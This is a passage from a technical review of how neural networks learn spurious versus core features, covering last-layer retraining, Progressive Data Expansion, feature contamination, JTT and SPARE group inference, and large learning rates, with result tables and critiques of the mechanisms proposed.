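Qiu and colleagues measured how well the hidden layer retained the spurious feature by refitting the output weights to predict it on balanced data. If the refitted network predicts the feature well, the hidden layer still represents it, whether or not the original output used it.

With parities of degree 4 and 10 and a strong correlation, the spurious feature remained easy to recover even after extended training. The total weight in the spurious neurons also stayed high in both layers, even with regularization. When the majority share was about 0.6, both measures fell as the network learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues describe this as forgetting without a change in the training data, unlike catastrophic forgetting, which happens when a network moves on to different data.

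LaBonte and Muthukumar saw less forgetting in the XOR model, where the spurious feature did not disappear completely even when the minority was large.

The best spurious margin can't explain the contrast by itself, because it halves at every minority share. At a majority share of 0.6, it falls from 0.41 to 0.20 but never to zero. Lemma 4 may explain the rest, though nobody has tested this. A spurious neuron is shielded from the core gradient only while its spurious weights are much larger than its core weights. A margin of 0.41 requires smaller spurious weights than one of 2.20, so the core gradient should redirect these neurons more easily under a weak correlation.

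### How last-layer retraining works

Refitting the output weights on balanced data changes what the spurious neurons are worth. At ε = 1/2, the best spurious margin is log 1 = 0 for every core margin, so the new output layer has no reason to use them. Qiu and colleagues compared the average output weights of the two groups of neurons before and after refitting:

| Feature type and data used for refitting | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Ratio |
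|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, before refitting | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Parity, original correlated data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| Parity, balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase, before refitting | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Staircase, original correlated data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Staircase, balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

All the weights shrink, so the ratio is more informative than the weights themselves. Balanced data nearly eliminates the spurious neurons' output weights. The exact ratios are imprecise because 0.01 is rounded; for parities, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 38 to 114. Refitting on the original data with a heavy penalty on large weights also helps, but for staircases it raises the ratio by only about a fifth.

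These weights are better evidence for separate neurons than the success of last-layer retraining is, because retraining can also succeed when every neuron mixes the two features. Suppose one neuron computes y + 2b and another computes 2y + b, where y is the core feature and b the spurious one. Twice the second minus the first is 3y, so the retrained layer could remove b, but it would need both neurons. In the parity and staircase networks, it discards one group of neurons almost entirely, as we would expect if that group carried only the spurious feature.

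The margins also explain why Qiu and colleagues found that refitting helps most early in training. With a 10% minority and the best spurious output, minority predictions become correct only once the core margin exceeds ½ log 17, or about 1.42. Below that threshold, the network has learned some of the core feature but still gets the minority wrong, and setting the spurious margin to zero corrects those predictions.

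They also found that a small amount of balanced data gives most of the benefit. The formula for the best spurious-only margin predicts a similar pattern. Raising the minority share from 1% to 10% lowers the margin from 4.60 to 2.20, but the margin reaches zero only when the share is 50%.

Refitting can't add core features that the hidden layer hasn't learned. Qiu and colleagues tested refitting on their staircase problem with 60,000 examples and on their images of cats and dogs.

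| Dataset | Accuracy before refitting | After refitting on balanced data | Network trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 78% | 81% | 88% |
| Cats and dogs | 69% | 78% | 85% |

Refitting closed about a third of the gap in the first case and about half in the second. The remaining gap suggests that the correlation had left the networks with poorer hidden features.

The best-known results for last-layer retraining are the Waterbirds scores that Kirichenko et al. and Izmailov et al. published in 2022. These scores are weak evidence on whether training on correlated data creates core neurons, because the pretrained networks already had features that identified the birds well. The networks that Kirichenko et al. trained on stacked images are better evidence, because they learned their core features from the correlated data itself. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that the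 separation between spurious and core neurons in their XOR runs justifies last-layer retraining, which is reasonable for small networks but still an extrapolation for large ones.

### Which subnetwork does training select?

Li and colleagues assume the two subnetworks exist and use evolutionary game theory to study which one training strengthens. The theory describes how strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. In their model, the players are the training examples. An example's strategy is the subnetwork, core or shortcut, that its gradient mainly trains, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls.

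With the squared loss, the payoff is roughly the example's remaining error times how well its gradient agrees with the update. Let I_c and I_s be the amounts of training that the core and shortcut subnetworks have already received, and let κ, between 0 and 1, measure the interference between them. (The paper writes γ for κ.) Up to a common factor, the payoffs are:

| Example's strategy | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
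|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 − I_c + κI_s | −κ(1 − I_c + κI_s) |
| Shortcut | κ(1 − I_s − κI_c) | 1 − I_s − κI_c |

One of the paper's simulations starts with I_c = 0.02 and I_s = 0.4, because the network learns the shortcut first. If we set κ to 0.5 for illustration, the core strategy has a payoff of 1.18 when the update agrees with it and −0.59 when it doesn't. The shortcut strategy's payoffs are 0.59 when the update agrees with it and 0.30 when it doesn't. Every example gets its highest payoff when all of them use the core strategy, but a single example using it alone does worse than it would with the shortcut. The core strategy has the higher payoff only when more than 57% of the examples use it.

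Li and colleagues then let each example switch strategy at random with a small probability. In full-batch training, about 57% of the examples must switch for the population to leave the all-shortcut state, compared with about 43% for the all-core state. The population therefore ends up in the all-shortcut state as the switching probability tends to zero. Li and colleagues prove this for full-batch gradient descent under conditions on κ and the amounts of training.

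The paper proves the opposite for mini-batches when there are enough examples. Random grouping can put core-strategy examples together in one batch, where they get the full 1.18. One such batch can be enough to make the core strategy look better on average.

This result is hard to apply to real training because it concerns the limit of infinite time. If 10% of examples use the core strategy, their share of a random batch of 128 almost never exceeds 20%, so the favorable grouping is extremely rare. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their model of mini-batches is approximate.

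The conclusion about full batches conflicts with the gradient calculations for two-layer networks, where the exact average gradient still pushes core neurons towards the core feature even when the spurious output is at its best value. This growth doesn't require batch noise, though noise might help a network in which no neuron yet responds to the core bits. The results differ because Li and colleagues assume the game's rules for how examples change strategy instead of deriving them from gradient descent.

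One experiment compared full-batch training with training in batches of 128 on colored digits whose color matched the label 90% of the time. Both networks fitted the training set perfectly. The examples' gradients clustered by color after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training. This fits the theory, but smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, which could contribute to the difference.

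Accuracy on new images with the same correlation was 97.10% for the full-batch network and 98.06% for the mini-batch one. Using color alone would give about 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about the digits. Even if every error fell in the minority group, the full-batch network would have classified about 71% of that group correctly and the mini-batch network about 81%.

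## What happens when the early phase of training is changed

If the spurious feature dominates because it grows first, removing its early lead should change what the network learns. Researchers have tried balancing the first training examples, using the network's outputs from early in training to find the minority group, and raising the learning rate.

### Why balanced data removes the spurious gradient

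In Deng and colleagues' model, each step changes a neuron's spurious projection by

3η β_s³ q_s² × [(1 − ε) × majority loss weight − ε × minority loss weight]

where each loss weight is an average over its group. At the start, both are about 1/2. If ε is also 1/2, the bracket is zero, however large the spurious feature is. The core gradient has no such subtraction, so the core feature grows as usual. Deng and colleagues state this as Lemma 3.1: on balanced data, the gradient along the spurious direction is zero from the beginning of training.

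The lemma is exact only if the spurious feature contributes nothing to the output. Random starting weights give it a small contribution, m_s. If the core feature contributes m_c to every margin, the bracket becomes

½ [g(m_c + m_s) − g(m_c − m_s)]

The loss weight g falls as the margin rises, so the bracketed term has the opposite sign to m_s, and training pushes the spurious contribution back towards zero. The proof omits this effect because it treats all loss weights as equal, but including it strengthens the conclusion.

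### Progressive Data Expansion

Deng and colleagues built a training method on this lemma, called Progressive Data Expansion (PDE). It requires knowing each training example's group.

1. Divide the training set into four groups by label and spurious feature.
2. Draw a warm-up set with equally many examples from each group. The smallest group limits its size, so Waterbirds gives 4 × 56 = 224 images.
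3. Train on the warm-up set for a fixed number of steps, using momentum.
4. Add a few randomly chosen examples from the remaining data, train for several more passes, and repeat.
5. Keep the weights that had the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

"Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation" tests progressive data expansion (PDE) on an artificial dataset with a 2% minority and a spurious feature five times as large as the core feature. It also tests adding all the remaining data at once after the warm-up, and resetting the momentum to zero at that point.

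| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 97.71% |
| Warm-up, then all data at once, momentum reset | 67.69% | 98.87% |
| Warm-up, then all data at once | 74.24% | 99.00% |
| PDE, momentum reset | 92.51% | 94.80% |
| PDE | 93.01% | 93.04% |

An appendix to the paper gives 94.32% for the full method instead of 93.01%. The warm-up accounts for most of the improvement, as the lemma predicts, and adding the data gradually contributes another 19 points.

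The best worst-group score comes with the lowest average accuracy. In these data, the core patch has length 0.2 and the noise patch has a typical length of 0.78, so a network that relies on the core feature still makes mistakes. The networks that received all the data at once used both features, which gives better predictions on data that follow the training pattern.

The loss weights explain why a warm-up can have a lasting effect. When training moves to the unbalanced data, the push on a still-unlearned spurious feature is proportional to ρ g(m_c), so the core feature now slows the learning of the spurious one. A core margin of 2 cuts the push to 24% of its value in an untrained network, and a margin of 4 cuts it to 4%.

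This protection is probably temporary. If the minority share is below 1/2, the best spurious margin is positive no matter how large the core margin is, so prolonged training on the full dataset should bring the spurious feature back. Step 5 of PDE avoids this by choosing weights from before the spurious feature returns.

### Does momentum protect the core feature?

Deng and colleagues explain the lasting effect differently. After the warm-up, momentum's running average of past gradients points along the core feature, and they argue that this amplifies learning of that feature when the new data arrive.

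The results on artificial data give this explanation little support. Resetting the momentum lowered PDE's worst-group accuracy by only half a point, and the scores have no error bars. The reset lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when all the data were added at once, so momentum may help to absorb a sudden change. But momentum cannot preserve the warm-up for long. With the momentum coefficient of 0.9 used in the experiments, the warm-up gradients make up less than 1% of the running average after 44 steps, while the warm-up's effect on the weights lasts much longer.

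Resetting the momentum had a larger effect on Waterbirds, where the network soon began to use the background and its accuracy fell quickly. The two-layer theory doesn't predict this, because the first expansion adds only 10 images to a balanced set of 224. ρ is therefore at most about 0.04, and the spurious gradient should remain small with or without momentum. The result shows that resetting the optimizer matters in that network, but it doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism.

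PDE worked well on real data overall:

| Dataset | Standard training | After warm-up | After expansion | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 92.9% |
| Faces labeled by hair color | 45.0% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| Toxic online comments | 58.2% | 67.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining, which leaves the early phase unchanged, had higher worst-group accuracy than PDE on Waterbirds and lower on the other two datasets. The retraining step used validation data for training, whereas PDE used it only to choose when to stop.

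The Waterbirds run is also a weak test of whether the core feature keeps its lead on unbalanced data. The training schedule implies that the average selected network had seen only about 270 of the 4,795 images after about five expansions. At least 41% of those were minority images, so the network had trained on nearly balanced data throughout. It had also started from pretrained weights.

### Networks can learn features unrelated to the label

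Balancing the groups removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, but the network may still learn the feature. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a two-layer ReLU network can learn features that are uncorrelated with the label.

Each input is a sum of many perpendicular features. The core features take the sign of the label, while the background features take random values between 0 and 1 regardless of the label. The network trains on fresh batches, with fixed output weights and a penalty on large hidden weights.

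As a neuron with a positive output weight learns the core features, it becomes active for nearly all positive examples and inactive for nearly all negative ones. If a background feature averages 0.5, the positive examples, which make up half the data, push the neuron's weight on this feature up by ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, in units of the step size. Negative examples would push it down by the same amount, but they have no effect because the neuron is inactive for them, so the weight grows. In a linear network, every neuron is always active, so the two pushes cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that the background weights in this case stay close to zero.

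Neurons for both classes acquire positive background weights, so the background makes active neurons respond more strongly without favoring either class. But if the background features turn negative in new data, which they never did in training, they can switch off neurons that detect the core features. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss tends to zero on data like the training set but not on the shifted data.

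This result conflicts less with Deng and colleagues' lemma than it seems to, because the assumptions differ:

| | Deng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the features | Separate patches | Added together in one input |
| Values of the uncorrelated feature | Equal numbers of +1 and −1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Activation | Cubic | ReLU |
| Test data | Combinations present in training | Background values absent from training |

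The argument depends on the positive average. If only the class determined whether a neuron was active, a background of +1s and −1s would average to zero over the examples that activated it. Glasgow's XOR theorem, where the inputs contain many noise bits, covers such a case.

The separate patches matter too. Suppose both features had size 1 and shared a patch in Deng and colleagues' model. With equal loss weights and perfectly balanced data, the cubic activation would change the spurious projection at each step by

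3η q_c q_s

As a neuron learned the core feature, its spurious projection would also grow in whichever direction it had started. Neither paper gives this calculation. Different neurons start in different directions, so their spurious contributions could partly cancel in the output, but the hidden weights would still contain the spurious feature. The cancellation lemma therefore depends on keeping the features separate.

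Zhang and colleagues also trained an image network on photographs padded with red pixels that had no relation to the label. Visualizations of its learned features differed clearly in color from those of a network trained on the original photographs. This suggests that deep networks learn uncorrelated features too, but the visualizations don't measure any loss of accuracy. The theorem also doesn't show that balanced training leaves worst-group accuracy low, because each group contains only background values that appear in the training data.

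### Finding the minority group from an early network

PDE needs group labels, which most datasets lack. If a network learns the spurious feature first, its early behavior should reveal which examples belong to the minority.

Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method that Yang and colleagues use for comparison, trains a network for a limited time and collects the training examples that it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on a dataset with extra copies of those examples. This works best if the first run stops when the network has learned the spurious feature but little of the core feature, so that it misclassifies exactly the minority group.

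Yang and colleagues' own method, SPARE, looks for a gap between the groups' outputs instead. It stops the first network after one or two passes through the data and divides each class into clusters according to the outputs. It then trains with a sampling rule that draws examples from small clusters more often. A corollary of their early-training theorem justifies this. With balanced classes, the average outputs of the majority and minority within a class differ by about

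2ηζ²t ρ‖v_s‖² / d

which is twice the spurious contribution. The core feature shifts both groups equally, so it doesn't affect the gap.

SPARE can therefore succeed when JTT fails. In the linear example with the larger background, the label times the output at ηt = 1 is 0.95 for the majority and −0.35 for the minority, and both methods can find the minority. At ηt = 5 the values are 0.98 and 0.28. JTT now has no mistakes to collect, but the outputs still form two clusters that SPARE can separate. By ηt = 20 the gap has shrunk to 0.07, and a little noise would hide it.

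On standard benchmarks, SPARE had the higher worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Faces labeled by hair color | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Cars with two spurious features | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% |

Better detection explains only part of SPARE's advantage over JTT. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with JTT's copying on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, 3.1 points above JTT's. SPARE's sampling rule accounted for the remaining 5.4 points.

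They also trained a network from random weights on part of ImageNet, without knowing in advance which shortcuts it contained. Clusters from the eighth pass through the data showed that the network was using green leaves to recognize insects. This was later than on the benchmarks, where most networks were pretrained. SPARE placed 92.8% of the minority examples in the right group, compared with 82.6% for JTT.

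### When early detection fails

Both methods depend on a distinct spurious phase, which staircase features lack. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens without this phase. They paused the first network after every pass, inferred the minority group, and compared it with the true one using the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples the groups share divided by the number in at least one of them. A score of 1 means a perfect match. If the groups are the same size, a score of 0.5 means they share two-thirds of their examples.

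JTT and SPARE found the minority examples for parities, colored digits and Waterbirds, which have a distinct spurious phase. On the staircase problem with 60,000 examples and on the images combining cats and dogs with trucks and cars, their score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time.

In a staircase problem, a network's mistakes are a poor guide to which examples belong to the minority. Suppose the spurious staircase has degree 7, the minority makes up 10% of the data, and the early network predicts from the first spurious bit alone. This bit matches the full spurious feature 65.6% of the time, so the network misclassifies 37.5% of all examples. Fewer than a fifth of those belong to the minority, and the Jaccard score between the misclassified examples and the minority is 0.16. Learning the rest of the spurious staircase would remove the majority mistakes, but by then the network has also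 learned enough of the core staircase to classify some minority examples correctly.

Acting on these inferred groups made the networks worse. Qiu and colleagues tested four detection methods, including two that select the examples with the largest loss or the largest disagreement between networks. On balanced data, the resulting accuracies were as follows:

| Dataset | Without intervention | With the four methods |
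|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 78% | 35% to 64% |
| Cats and dogs | 69% | 39% to 58% |

Worst-group accuracy after the second training run was only 42% on the staircase and 53% on the images, even with the best group inferred at any stopping time.

Some of these accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that the early network already uses the first core bit, so many of its mistakes are examples in which that bit disagrees with the label. Copying these examples many times can reverse the bit's correlation with the label, and the second network then learns the reversed correlation.

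### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that just raising the learning rate makes networks rely less on spurious features. They trained networks at different constant learning rates, usually until each network classified the whole training set correctly, and tested them on data without the spurious correlation. They stopped raising the rate when training diverged or accuracy collapsed.

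Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons on parities with a 10% minority. They also used colored digits and pairs of digits with a 2.5% minority, and digits combined with photographs with a 10% minority. On the image datasets they compared five architectures, from fully connected networks to a 101-layer network. They averaged most results over at least three random starts.

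Higher learning rates improved accuracy across these datasets and architectures. On colored digits and pairs of digits, accuracy rose from roughly 70% at low rates to roughly 90% at high ones. On ImageNet, which has no deliberately added shortcut, the gain was only about 1.5 percentage points. High rates did as well as or better than changes to batch size, momentum or regularization when accuracy, use of the core feature and ease of shrinking the network were considered together.

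The two-layer analyses do not predict this effect. In their growth equations, the learning rate η only scales each step, so if steps are small, doubling η and halving the number of steps produces nearly the same weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem also assumes that steps are not large.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the weights and outputs grow quickly, so a network that follows the spurious feature becomes very confident. In their account, its confident errors on the minority examples then produce losses that dominate the batch. They prove that multiplying such a network's outputs by k makes the ratio of minority to majority loss grow like k e^(αk) for some positive α.

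That ratio overstates the minority's influence on training, because the gradient depends on loss weights rather than losses. If the spurious feature alone gives margins of m and −m, the ratio of total minority to total majority loss weight is

ε e^m / (1 − ε)

Suppose a two-class model uses only the spurious feature, which gives the right class for most examples and the wrong class for a minority fraction ε. Each example's loss weight is the size of the loss gradient with respect to its margin. The minority's total loss weight exceeds the majority's only when the margin m is above log((1 − ε)/ε), which is also the margin that minimizes the loss for this model. With a 2.5% minority, this threshold is 3.66. At that margin, the minority accounts for 79% of the loss but exactly half of the total loss weight.

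For the minority to dominate the gradient, then, the network must overshoot its best spurious margin. The idealized XOR neuron does so only if ηR exceeds 1. With a 10% minority, that requires η above about 2.5, which is 50 times the rate in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations. (Learning rates in deep networks are on a different scale, so this threshold does not carry over to them.)

Small batches could cause overshooting at lower learning rates. If minority examples make up 2.5% of the data and each batch has 100 examples, about 8% of batches contain no minority examples, so nothing in those batches counteracts the growth of the spurious feature. Li and colleagues' comparison of full-batch and small-batch training is consistent with these fluctuations between batches playing a role, but the XOR theorem uses batches large enough to suppress them.

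Overshooting the best spurious margin would reverse spurious growth but not necessarily speed up core learning. The push on the core feature, ε + ρ g(m), keeps falling as the spurious margin m rises. With a 2.5% minority, it drops from 0.049 at the best margin to 0.025 when m is very large. A larger output weight could offset this drop in a neuron that holds both features, but not in a separate core neuron.

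The evidence for the mechanism is mainly a correlation. Across learning rates, networks whose minority examples reached a higher peak share of the batch loss also had higher test accuracy. Both quantities rise with the learning rate, so one need not cause the other. Training also stopped at perfect training accuracy, so networks with different rates may have stopped at different values of ηt, and those with higher rates may simply have gone further through the same sequence of learning. Comparing networks at equal ηt, with fresh examples in every batch, would show whether a higher learning rate changes what the network learns or only how far it gets in that sequence.
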